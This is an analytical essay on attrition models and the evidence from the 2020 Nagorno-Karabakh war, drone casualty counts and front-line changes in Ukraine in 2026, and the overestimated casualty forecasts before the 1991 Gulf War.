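The overall loss ratio of nearly seven to one varied widely by type of equipment. Guns and trucks usually stay behind the front, where Azerbaijani drones could reach the Armenians' but the Armenians had little that could reach Azerbaijan's. Infantry fighting vehicles carry soldiers into close combat, and Azerbaijan had more of these destroyed than the Armenians did, 50 against 32. Nearly half of the Armenian losses were captures, which partly result from defeat, since a retreating army leaves equipment behind. Excluding captures, the overall ratio falls to 4.1 and the ratio for tanks to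 2.8.

Oryx also lists the cause of many Armenian losses. Of the 144 tanks itemised as destroyed, it attributes 85 to TB2s, 13 to loitering munitions and 23 to Spike missiles, an Israeli anti-tank weapon. It gives no cause for the other 23. It attributes about nine in ten of the destroyed towed guns to TB2s. It gives almost no causes for Azerbaijan's losses.

The death tolls were much closer. Azerbaijan eventually announced 2,906 soldiers killed and the Armenians 3,825, a ratio of 1.3. The first official figures, which AP reported in December 2020, were almost equal, at 2,783 for Azerbaijan and at least 2,718 for the Armenians. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights counted 541 dead among Syrians fighting for Azerbaijan, which denies having used them. Adding them to Azerbaijan's final figure lowers the ratio from 1.3 to 1.1.

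Population records provide a rough check on the governments' figures. Among people aged 15 to 49, about 3,400 more died in 2020 than expected from earlier years in Azerbaijan, and about 3,100 more in Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh together. These estimates are uncertain, and Armenia did not register some of its war dead until 2021, but they make it unlikely that Azerbaijan hid a very large number of deaths or that it lost few soldiers.

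### What the cameras missed

Drones film their own attacks, while artillery and infantry usually don't, so images of destroyed equipment can overstate the share that drones destroyed. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, compared Oryx's list of losses shown in images with the total that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed after the war that his forces had destroyed. The list covered nearly 60 per cent of that total, and drones were responsible for 75 per cent of the losses on it. Drones therefore destroyed at least about 45 per cent of Aliyev's total, and up to about 85 per cent if they also destroyed everything missing from the list.

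Filming can exaggerate the role of drones. Suppose drones destroyed 500 targets and other weapons destroyed another 500, and cameras recorded 90 per cent of the drone kills but only 30 per cent of the others. The record would contain 450 drone kills and 150 others, or 60 per cent of all losses. Drones would account for 75 per cent of the recorded losses, the same share Hecht found, although they had caused only half of the total.

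Even video of a strike may not show which weapon was used. Hecht notes that TB2s filmed attacks by loitering munitions, so some of the kills credited to TB2s may have been made by other drones. The Azerbaijani government also chose which videos to release and published hits but never misses, so the videos can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The ratio between the two sides' losses has a similar bias. Azerbaijan had the drones and ended up holding the battlefield, so its forces could photograph far more wrecks. If cameras recorded nine in ten Armenian losses but only one in three Azerbaijani ones, the true ratio for all equipment would be about 2.6 instead of 6.9. These rates are invented, but the bias probably does run in this direction. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) reproduced Oryx's 2 November count of 177 Armenian and 26 Azerbaijani tanks,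 a ratio of 6.8. The tank ratio later fell to 4.1, partly because of the last week's fighting but probably also because pictures of Azerbaijani losses took longer to appear.

### What each ratio does to the coefficients

Under the linear law, the equipment losses imply that the Azerbaijanis were 6.9 times as effective as the Armenians, while the deaths imply a ratio of 1.3.

For the square law, with B as Azerbaijan's strength and R as the Armenian strength,

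b/r = (Armenian losses / Azerbaijani losses) × (R/B).

If losses are measured in deaths and R is Armenia's 42,000 soldiers, b/r is about 0.8, which means that each Azerbaijani soldier was slightly less effective than each Armenian soldier. Adding the Karabakh army's 40,000 men to R doubles b/r to 1.6.

A single coefficient for each side mixes two kinds of fighting. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, which the British think tank published during the war, reported that Azerbaijani casualties were concentrated among the troops attacking at the front, while the Armenians were losing men and equipment throughout their rear. A better model would separate the two:

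dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB − hD,

where D is the number of Azerbaijani drones in use and h is the number of Armenian units that each disables per day. The equipment ratio mostly reflects h. If an analyst used it to estimate b, the model would predict that Azerbaijani infantry could take trenches with few losses, which they could not. The ratio of deaths says more about b and r, but it hides the damage that drones did to the Armenian army's supplies and artillery. That damage would have reduced r as the war went on.

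### What an analyst could have calculated beforehand

The square law, applied to troop numbers from September 2020, predicts a different winner depending on whether the Karabakh army is counted. Assuming troops of equal quality, Azerbaijan's 67,000 have about 2.6 times the fighting strength of Armenia's 42,000 and win a fight to the finish with about 52,000 left. Adding the Karabakh army gives the Armenian side 1.5 times Azerbaijan's strength, and it wins with about 47,000 left. Neither calculation includes the reservists and volunteers who joined during the war.

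An analyst comparing defence budgets would have predicted the right winner, but not how Azerbaijan would win or how long it would take. To predict those, the analyst would have needed to know h and, above all, how many drones the Armenian air defences could stop.

Recent experience suggested that Armenian forces could stop many drones. In a four-day skirmish in July 2020, according to an Armenian general whom Hecht quotes, they shot down more than a dozen Israeli attack drones. Watling thinks that such small clashes, which usually favoured the Armenians, misled them about the military balance. Azerbaijan then added the TB2, which it may have bought as late as June. A loitering munition has to fly up to its target, within range of ordinary anti-aircraft guns, but a TB2 can fire from beyond their range. A value of h fitted to the July fighting would therefore not have reflected the TB2.

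An expert could have foreseen some of this by comparing the range of the TB2's missiles with that of the Armenian systems. But air defences in Libya and Syria had shot down some TB2s, so the expert would also have had to judge how well the Armenian crews would perform.

Even after the war, h is hard to estimate. Hecht counted 563 confirmed drone kills, about 13 a day. The rate was perhaps 22 a day if drones destroyed the same share of Aliyev's full total. Both rates are estimates of hD, the kills by all the drones together. Calcara and colleagues list the number of TB2s as unknown, so nobody outside the Azerbaijani and Turkish armed forces can work out how many kills each one averaged.

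### Rival explanations of the victory

*The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Rubin, 2020) made one of the strongest cases for drones. Rubin, who once directed Israel's missile defence programme, called the war the "first postmodern conflict" because unmanned aircraft had overwhelmed a conventional army. But he also thought electronic warfare that blinded Armenian radars may have been the key, in which case the same drones might have achieved much less without it.

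Armenia's air defences were weak. Most were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Hecht explains that the shorter-range systems could not reach a TB2 drone before it fired, while the longer-range ones filtered out small, slow objects to avoid false alarms from things like birds. The Tor, a newer system, could threaten drones, but Armenia apparently had only six. The systems also shared little data, so one that detected a drone often could not pass its location to another that might hit it. Azerbaijan exploited these gaps by flying old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards the Armenian lines. When the Armenians switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their own positions to loitering munitions.

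The evidence is less clear on whether better defences would have helped much. Calcara and colleagues write that a Russian jamming system, which the Armenians brought in later, "proved very effective". But their source, *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system disrupted the drones for only four days. The study adds that the better missile systems probably shot down a few drones but arrived late and in small numbers.

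Drones also helped other weapons to hit. Watling argues that they let even Second World War-era guns fire cheap, unguided shells accurately, and that this is the lesson most relevant to larger armies. If so, counts of drone kills understate the drones' contribution, because a kill by a drone-directed shell counts as artillery or as an unknown cause. The role of manned aircraft is uncertain too. Watling wrote that neither side used its air force, while Hecht cites a figure of about 600 Azerbaijani sorties, mostly by ground-attack jets and helicopters.

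Other accounts put more weight on Azerbaijan's wealth and its alliance with Turkey. Turkey supplied drones, electronic warfare units and trained operators, and according to some sources that Calcara and colleagues cite, Turkish commanders ran the drone campaign. Erickson (2021), a retired US Army officer, stresses that the different arms of Azerbaijan's forces fought together in a joint operation. Drones could still have mattered under these explanations, because Azerbaijan used its money and Turkish help to get them and learn to use them.

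Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the Armenians could have saved themselves by using their forces better. Calcara and colleagues blame them for moving in large groups by daylight, using too little camouflage and placing air defences too far forward. Hecht replies that much of the land had no tall vegetation to hide in, and that strike videos show drones finding equipment under nets and among trees. Hidden troops also could not have moved up to counterattack.

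The videos cannot settle this, because Azerbaijan could film strikes only on targets it had found. They therefore leave out any camouflage that worked. For the same reason, footage of Armenians bunched together in the open does not show how common this was. CSIS saw the same mistakes on both sides, which suggests that poor fieldcraft explains the losses only in combination with Azerbaijan's drones.

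Infantry made the final breakthrough. According to Calcara and colleagues, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach Shusha, where about 2,000 Armenians were defending the town with tanks. Fog kept the drones from attacking, and the Azerbaijanis won in street fighting with portable anti-tank weapons and artillery support. Under the square law, each attacker would have had to be 25 times as effective as a defender to force a draw. The surprise approach and the artillery invalidate that figure, but an analyst who knew only the two head counts would have had no reason to expect an Azerbaijani victory.

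Infantry was still needed to take Shusha, despite the drones. But by then drones had been destroying Armenian guns and cutting off supplies for six weeks, so the battle doesn't show what the infantry could have done without them.

### The dispute over a drone revolution

Calcara and colleagues tested three claims they attribute to believers in a drone revolution: that drones favour the attacker, that they help weaker states against stronger ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected all three. They think success depends on how well each side hides its own forces and finds the enemy's, which requires skilled crews, radars and electronic warfare as well as drones.

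Their best evidence is the comparison between wars, because some of the same drones that did well against the Armenians did badly against better defences elsewhere. Their judgements about skill are weaker evidence because they, like Biddle, already knew who had won.

Their third claim would also find few defenders among people who have studied the war closely. CSIS calls the drones "game-changing" but warns against exaggerating their abilities. RUSI's researchers think that no single weapon was transformative. Kofman (2020), an American analyst of the Russian military, saw an evolution in air power and a familiar result, the destruction of a large ground force with poor air defences. Hecht argues that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded without drones, but that they did not win the war alone or make the ground battle easy. His figures support this. Artillery made up 38 per cent of the targets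 that drones were filmed hitting, trucks 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 per cent. Most of the strikes therefore fell behind the front, while Azerbaijani infantry were still taking heavy losses at it.

The main disagreement is about whether drones help weaker states. Calcara and colleagues note that drones helped the richer side in this war. Hecht argues that cheap drones provide much of what a powerful air force does to countries that can't afford one, such as Azerbaijan. Both are right about Azerbaijan, which was richer than Armenia but poorer than the countries with large air forces. Neither argument shows what would have happened if Armenia had bought the drones instead.

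### One war as a test of prediction

Even as a single case, the 2020 war is evidence against the general rule that analysts can use coefficients from the last round of fighting to predict the next. It cannot show how much each cause contributed to Azerbaijan's victory, because Azerbaijan had better drones, more money, Turkish help and a badly defended opponent all at once.

The losses also don't explain why the Armenians stopped when they did. Each side reported about 11,000 wounded (the Armenian figure includes the sick), so killed and wounded came to about 15,000 Armenians and 14,000 Azerbaijanis. That is about 18 per cent of the pre-war strength of the combined Armenian forces and 21 per cent of Azerbaijan's. A model in which armies give up after losing a fixed percentage of their troops would have predicted that Azerbaijan would stop first. The Armenian leaders gave up after losing Shusha,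 when the road to Armenia was under threat and they had no prospect of winning back the lost ground.

Experts watching the fighting found its course hard to judge. In the first week, Kofman (2020), in *Armenia-Azerbaijan War*, correctly expected the war to change who controlled the territory. By 14 October, less than four weeks before the war ended, Kofman and Nersisyan (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In*, thought the fighting might settle into "a battle of attrition" because Azerbaijan's tactical successes had not yet brought it a larger victory.

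The war's short length also limits how useful h is for forecasting. In Syria earlier in 2020, Turkish drones did great damage to government forces at first, but Calcara and colleagues report that Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians stopped using mobile phones, which had been giving away their positions. Hecht says that the Syrians recovered within two days. The Armenians never adapted to that extent, so Azerbaijan achieved its 13 confirmed drone kills a day against an opponent that had not yet learned to counter drones, whereas both sides in Ukraine have had years to adapt.

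## Losses and territory in the Ukraine war

By December 2026, Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine had lasted almost forty times as long as the 44-day war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Both armies use drones in huge numbers, and there are monthly figures for Russian casualties and for ground won and lost. In 2026 it was hard to find a connection between the two sets of figures, though there should be one if losses decide who advances.

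### From artillery to drones

Artillery did most of the damage in the first year. In *Putting Medical Boots on the Ground* (2023), Aaron Epstein and other surgeons attributed about 70 per cent of Ukrainian casualties to Russian artillery and rockets.

By early 2025 drones were causing most losses. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Nick Reynolds, February 2025) attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. A few weeks later Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the *New York Times* that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. In September 2026 drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russians killed or seriously wounded, or about 71 per cent, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026).

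These figures measure different losses (Ukrainian casualties, Russian equipment, casualties on both sides, and Russian casualties), so they don't form a single series. But together they show that drones replaced artillery as the main cause of these losses within about three years.

Russian death records that hackers took from the state statistics agency Rosstat in 2026 are consistent with this, but they can't confirm it. Drone warheads and artillery shells both kill by blast and fragments, so the records don't separate them. Meduza's *Blasts and shrapnel account for 92% of recorded Russian military deaths* (2026) reports that gunshots caused less than 2 per cent of the recorded deaths, so little of the killing resembles Lanchester's picture of riflemen shooting at each other.

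Drones now hit men and vehicles long before they reach the front. A Ukrainian military spokesman, Viktor Trehubov, said in September 2026 that the "kill zone" reached 20 kilometres and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. A soldier walking at 4 kilometres an hour would need five hours to cross a zone that deep. Whether he survives the walk may affect the outcome more than how he fights when he arrives.

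### Ukraine's count for 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. According to *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), by the ministry's news agency ArmyInform, units record every strike on video in the DELTA battlefield information system, and Brave1, a government defence-technology body, verifies each strike. The monthly figures below are also from ArmyInform, and the daily averages adjust for the length of each month.

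| Month | Russian casualties from drones | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 954 |
| February | 26,204 | 936 |
| March | 33,989 | 1,096 |
| April | 33,961 | 1,132 |
| May | 30,548 | 985 |
| June | 27,072 | 902 |
| July | 30,272 | 977 |
| August | 29,554 | 953 |
| September | 32,739 | 1,091 |
| 1–25 October | 27,829 | 1,113 |

Average daily losses, calculated by month, stayed within about 12 per cent of their mean of 1,013. At Kursk in 1943, daily German losses varied more than sixfold within two weeks, though daily figures naturally vary more than monthly averages.

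Total Russian casualties, as counted by Ukraine's General Staff, were much less steady. They reached record highs of 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November. ForUA's *Листопад став рекордним за втратами армії РФ* (2026) gives the General Staff's total for the first eleven months of the year as 449,404. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front every day, noted in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) that October was the fourth month in a row with more than 40,000 casualties. Subtracting these monthly figures from the eleven-month total gives limits for the earlier months. The October drone figure in the next table is an estimate that extends the pace of the first 25 days to the whole month.

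| Period in 2026 | Casualties from drones | All casualties | Drone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 181,346 | under 200,700 | over 90% |
| July–August | 59,826 | over 80,000 | under 75% |
| September | 32,739 | 46,230 | 71% |
| October | about 34,500 | 54,400 | about 63% |

Drones' share of casualties was therefore falling steeply when it stood at 70 per cent in September. Casualties from everything other than drones rose from fewer than 3,300 a month in the first half of the year to about 20,000 in October. If drones caused about as many casualties in November as in October, other weapons would account for half of November's record total.

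Other weapons are unlikely to have become six times as deadly within a few months. They may have caused more losses, but the two counts also come from different systems. The drone count requires a video and verification, so it could level off because crews ran short of drones or because verifiers ran short of time. The General Staff's total has no such limit, and the staff may have started counting more generously. The published totals don't show which of these explanations is right, so the narrow band may partly reflect how Ukraine counts losses.

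### Which way the front moved

According to ISW's measurements, Russian forces lost ground in both September and October 2026. In October they took 139.85 square kilometres and lost 167.14, a net loss of 27.29. They gained ground only in the Sumy and Zaporizhzhia regions and lost ground everywhere else, including in Donetsk, their main objective.

Analysts disagree about whether Russia gained or lost territory in November. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, cites ISW's figures of 196 square kilometres taken and a net Russian gain of less than 20. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that the Black Bird Group, a non-governmental organisation that also maps the war, found a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometres that month and 257 over three months. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It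 Did Not Turn*, used Ukrainian military data and found that Russia lost ground in the eastern Donbas region for a sixth week running at the end of November, but gained about 14 square kilometres near Kharkiv.

All these changes are tiny. Russia's net loss in October would move the line back by 27 metres if it were spread evenly along a 1,000-kilometre front. ISW's figures for March to November add up to a net Russian loss of about 300 square kilometres, which would move the same line back by about 300 metres. It is fair to say that the Russian advance stopped in 2026 and that the balance tipped slightly towards Ukraine, but not that Ukraine drove the Russian army back.

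The front line has also become hard to draw. Russian soldiers now slip past Ukrainian positions alone or in pairs and hide behind them, so in some areas both armies have men and neither has control. When ISW included these areas, its figure for the territory Russia lost in October rose from 27 to 76 square kilometres. More than a third of the ground Russia took in November was in places its soldiers had infiltrated in earlier months, so a map that counted infiltrated areas as Russian would have shown those gains earlier.

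### Steady losses and a moving front

Drone casualties in September and October, when Russia was losing ground, were close to those in March and April. An analyst could not have known from the drone series alone that the front would change direction in the autumn.

The attrition equation for drones and replacements, m − hD, predicts roughly this pattern, so the pattern does not refute attrition models. If the supply of drones (D) and their success rate (h) hold steady, losses can stay level for months while one army slowly shrinks and its front may start to give way.

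As in the salvo model, the result is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose that an army recruits 33,000 men a month and loses 35,000, and so shrinks by 2,000. If losses rise by 55 per cent to 54,400, it shrinks by 21,400, more than ten times as fast. If the estimate of 35,000 was 10 per cent too high, the army was in fact growing. ISW judges that Russia recruits fewer soldiers than it needs to replace its losses. If that is right, the Russian army is shrinking, but even an error smaller than those in any published casualty figure would change the estimated date at which it becomes too weak to attack.

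Saillofest reports a negative correlation between monthly Russian losses and territorial change from January 2025 to November 2026, which means that Russia tended to gain less ground in the months when it lost more men. This does not show that casualties stopped the advance, because losses mostly rose and gains mostly fell over the period, and any two series with opposite trends will have a negative correlation, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing neighbouring months would be a better test, and November does not fit the pattern. Casualties rose by a quarter from October, and by ISW's figures Russia went from a small net loss of territory to a small net gain.

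Commentators often calculate casualties per square kilometre, but the result depends mostly on whether they count all the land taken or only the net gain. In November, Russia lost about 350 men for every square kilometre it took, but more than 3,400 for every square kilometre of net gain. The second figure can't be calculated for October, because Russia made no net gain that month. Neither figure is an attrition coefficient or would help an analyst predict the next month.

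### Success rates for FPV drones

Many things must go right before an FPV drone disables anyone. Roughly,

chance of success = link holds × pilot finds the target × drone hits it × warhead explodes.

A drone strike succeeds only if the link to the pilot holds, the pilot finds a target, the drone hits it and the warhead detonates. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the strike succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A jammer that halves the chance of the link holding cuts that to 20 per cent. Software that made the link and the aim perfect would raise it from 41 to only 64 per cent, because the pilot must still find a target and the warhead must still detonate.

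Watling and Reynolds found that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it, but FPV drones wounded infantry much more reliably. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming.

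Jajcay's two rates describe the same team in the same months, yet one is about twice the other. To use either, a modeller must know whether D counts drones launched or attacks requested. Counting drones manufactured gives a still lower rate. If Ukraine had used the nearly 11,000 drones a day that Davis thought it could, the 1,013 daily casualties would mean about one for every eleven drones. This estimate is rough because some drones scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles, and the production figure is older than the casualty figure.

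### Why the coefficients do not stay constant

Each side keeps changing one of the factors in the formula, and the other side responds.

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out these signals with a stronger one on the same frequency. Pilots switch to other frequencies, and the enemy builds jammers for those too. The success rate can therefore differ between neighbouring brigades, or from one month to the next, with no change in the drone or the pilot.

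Jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, because their video and commands travel along a glass thread that the drone unwinds as it flies. Russian units began using these drones in 2024, and early in 2025 they used them to attack the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. The jammers that had protected traffic on the road were useless against them. However, the thread can snag or break, and its spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. Both armies have hung nets over important roads, which stop fibre-optic drones as well as radio-controlled ones.

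Terminal guidance also gets round jamming. The pilot flies the drone to within a few hundred metres of the target and marks the target on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. This helps because the radio link often fails in the last seconds, when the drone drops low or comes close to a jammer on a vehicle. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit needs almost seven drones for each hit at 15 per cent, and fewer than two at 75 per cent. The higher rate seems optimistic as an average for the whole front, because it leaves little room for drones that fail to find the target or have faulty warheads.

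Interceptor drones ram other drones or explode beside them, so fewer reach their targets. They cost far less than missiles. At the front they also shoot down reconnaissance drones, so attack-drone pilots find fewer targets even if no attack drones are shot down.

Ukraine's air defences, including interceptors, were stopping 83 per cent of Russia's long-range drones in late 2026 and more than three-quarters of the fast, jet-powered ones, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026). If the overall rate fell from 83 to 75 per cent, 25 of every 100 drones would get through instead of 17, and the damage would rise by almost half. Russia can cause such a fall just by sending more jet-powered drones. In the last week of November, Jomini of the West observed that Russia launched fewer drones than in any of the previous 13 weeks, but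 more of them were jet-powered and a larger share got through.

Dispersal makes targets harder to find. Russian infantry have largely given up attacking in armoured columns and instead infiltrate on foot, a few men at a time. A drone that hits such a group can hurt only two or three soldiers, and many groups pass unseen. The Russians have adapted what Biddle calls force employment to a more lethal weapon, and this has moved the fighting from Lanchester's square law towards his linear law.

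That worked for a while. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, said in late 2026 that infiltration was becoming less effective, because Ukrainian troops had become better at detecting the infiltrators and Russia had fewer men to send. By his account, the Russians advanced slowly, and only where they could keep up an almost continuous flow of infiltrators. Near the town of Dobropillia, the focus of the Russian offensive, attacks fell from 30 a day in October to 17 in November. Since Russian casualties on the whole front rose by a quarter in the same month, either each attack became much more costly or more of the losses happened outside attacks. (The General Staff may also have overcounted.)

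The drone series stayed steady despite all this change, perhaps because more and better drones made up for targets that were harder to find. If so, the steadiness is a coincidence and could end as soon as one change outpaces the other. Over a longer period, the series rose. Mykhailo Fedorov, the Ukrainian minister who ran the drone programme, told the *Guardian* that drone teams had killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025. A year later the monthly figure was 82 per cent higher.

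### How much the drones do by themselves

Most of the drones behind these figures had little autonomy. In a typical attack in 2024 and 2025, one soldier found a target on video from a reconnaissance drone, and another steered an FPV drone into it. Bondar reported that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI features. She found partial autonomy in tasks such as navigation and the final approach, but no fully autonomous weapons in regular use.

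In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian attack drone called the V2U and concluded that it could search for and select targets without a pilot. The Ukrainian company Swarmer told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that troops had used its software in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones. A person chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when.

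Terminal guidance is autonomous only in a narrow sense, because a person picks the target and the weapon then follows and strikes it. Jamming no longer affects the last few hundred metres of flight, but the guidance does not help find the target in the first place. Software that could reliably find hidden soldiers would change the mathematics of attrition much more.

The Ukrainian ministry's monthly figures count all drones together, whether or not a pilot steered them to the end of their flight. Analysts therefore can't use the figures to calculate how much autonomy added to Russian losses in 2026, or to determine whether more pilots would have had the same effect.

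### How far to trust the figures

A Ukrainian drone unit earns points when it proves on video that it has killed a soldier or destroyed a vehicle. It can exchange the points for drones, electronic warfare equipment and other gear on an internal marketplace. Crews therefore have a strong reason to film and submit every hit, so the count probably misses fewer hits than any comparable record from an earlier war. They also have a reason to overclaim. The video requirement prevents them from inventing hits outright, but two crews can film the same casualty from different angles, and viewers often can't tell whether a man lying still is dead, badly wounded or pretending. Jajcay wrote that most of his team's flights went against targets that another weapon had already hit. If Brave1 doesn't recognise that two videos show the same Russian soldier, it counts him twice.

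The points also affect what pilots attack. In 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing infantry, and pilots with a choice between a soldier and a truck had a new reason to choose the soldier. Fedorov said that the number of units taking part rose from 95 in August to 400 in September of that year. Some of the increase in drone casualties since then may come from changes in the scheme. (The videos have a further use as material for training AI, which is another reason to collect as many as possible.)

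Both governments have an interest in misrepresenting the scale of Russian losses. High figures encourage Ukraine's soldiers and allies, while Russia benefits from not disclosing its losses. Russia has published no figure for its battlefield losses since September 2022 and dismisses independent estimates, according to Hancock (2026) in *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*.

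The Rosstat leak is the best check on the Ukrainian claims because the Russian state collected the data for its own use. The files contain nearly 11.7 million death records from January 2021 to 29 September 2026. Journalists at Meduza and Mediazona, two Russian outlets in exile, found at least 490,000 military deaths among them. *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (The Moscow Times, 2026) explains that they identified these deaths by where and how people died and whether the record mentioned military service. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) argues that the data is genuine, partly because it agrees with the outlet's own list of named dead.

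Volunteers compile that list from obituaries, local news and relatives' posts. It had reached 248,800 names by 11 September, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). After years of work, the volunteers had found only about half of the deaths that the state had registered.

The journalists' full estimate is about 700,000 because it also includes missing soldiers (Meduza, *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine*, 2026). About 30 per cent of that total is therefore a judgement about men whose deaths nobody has registered.

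If the estimate is right, the General Staff can't have greatly exaggerated Russian casualties. It put the total at about 1.2 million Russians killed and wounded by the end of 2025, and about 1.5 million by the end of September 2026. If the true total were half that, more than nine in ten casualties would have to be deaths, which is not credible even in a war where drones attack the wounded and the men who come to fetch them. The leaked data can be used to check the total over four and a half years but not yet the monthly figures, because registration runs months behind the fighting and the data stops in September 2026, just before the two months with the highest Ukrainian claims.

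Ukrainian losses are much harder to establish. Ukraine publishes no monthly figures, and there has been no leak of comparable size. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, while CSIS researchers had estimated between 100,000 and 140,000 deaths by the end of 2025. Dividing the Russian figures by these gives between 3.5 and 13 Russian deaths for each Ukrainian one. Even the lower ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the Ukrainian figures are at least seven months older than the Russian ones.

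Under the linear law, that ratio is the relative effectiveness of the two armies. This war's public data therefore leave the most important number in the model uncertain by a factor of almost four. The drone count is detailed but covers only the losses that one side inflicted, and an attrition model needs losses on both sides.

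## War forecasts tested against what happened

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, several analysts published estimates of how many casualties the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqi army out. This is one of the few cases in which people ran attrition models before a war and made the results public. The table lists the main forecasts reported in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

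| Forecaster | Method | Expected length of the ground war | Expected US casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department (press reports, September 1990) | Computer wargames | Not reported | 20,000–30,000 |
| Barry Posen (November) | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | About 20 days | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein (December) | His adaptive dynamic model | 15–21 days | 3,000–16,000 |
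| Trevor Dupuy (December and January) | His combat model, run for several plans of attack | 10–30 days | 1,451–16,645 |
| John Mearsheimer (January 1991) | A comparison of the two armies without a model | A week or less | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| What happened | | Four days | 148 killed, 467 wounded |

Posen, Epstein, Dupuy and Mearsheimer all expected the American-led coalition to win, and it did. But the numerical forecasts of losses were far too high. Epstein's lowest figure was about five times the real total, Posen's more than six times, and the Defense Department's more than thirty. (Accidents and other causes bring American deaths to just under 400, as Brookings' *Counting Casualties* notes, but the forecasts were mainly about combat.)

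### Why the Gulf War forecasts were too high

Dupuy's figures depended heavily on the plan of attack. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016), he expected 10,190 to 11,290 American casualties in a frontal assault, but only 2,422 to 6,809 if the coalition first wore the Iraqis down with bombing and raids. He allowed for an error of about 50 per cent either way, but the real total was less than half the lowest figure for any plan with a ground attack. It fell within his range of 380 to 630 for a war fought only from the air, but that is a coincidence, since the coalition also attacked on the ground.

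Some of the error came from the troop counts. Dupuy assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 in the coalition. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) compares these figures with a later US Air Force survey, which found about 336,000 Iraqis in and near Kuwait in January 1991. Only 200,000 to 220,000 remained when the ground war began, mostly because many had deserted under the bombing. The coalition had about 540,000. Under the square law, the corrected numbers raise the coalition's relative fighting strength about eightfold. Dupuy's model does not use the square law, but an error of this size would distort any model based on troop numbers.

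Dupuy also misjudged the quality of the Iraqi army. He had estimated that Israeli troops were 3.43 times as effective as Iraqi troops in 1973. The Dupuy Institute explains that he then mistakenly gave the Iraqis credit for experience gained in their war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Dupuy defended his quality factor by arguing that it changes slowly, so an analyst can carry it from one war to the next. He had a plausible reason to adjust it for the Iraqis, but the change made his forecast worse.

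In March 1991 Dupuy ran the model again with corrected assumptions and got 70 Americans killed and 417 wounded in the ground war. That is much closer to the actual losses, but he chose the corrections after the war, so the result is a fit to known losses rather than a forecast. He did not publish the details of the calculation.

Epstein defended his model differently, saying that the Iraqis had not resisted and that "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply" (*Doomsday for War Forecasts*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). A model of two armies shooting at each other can't describe one army surrendering, but a government deciding whether to attack needs to know whether the enemy will resist. If the forecaster can withdraw the forecast when the enemy doesn't resist, it is hard to see what result would count against the model. American commanders did not foresee the collapse either, and had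 stocked 60 days of supplies.

*The Perfect Enemy* remarks that even after the war, well-known military commentators explained the American success almost without mentioning the morale of the Iraqi troops.

The early official forecasts may have been too high partly because they led to a change of plan. They probably assumed a frontal attack by a single US Army corps and a force of Marines. The Bush administration, worried about casualties, chose a flanking attack by two corps instead. A forecast that leads a government to avoid a costly attack will look wrong even if it was right about that attack. This doesn't explain the error in the later forecasts, because the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of fighting in mid-February 1991, when the new plan was in place.

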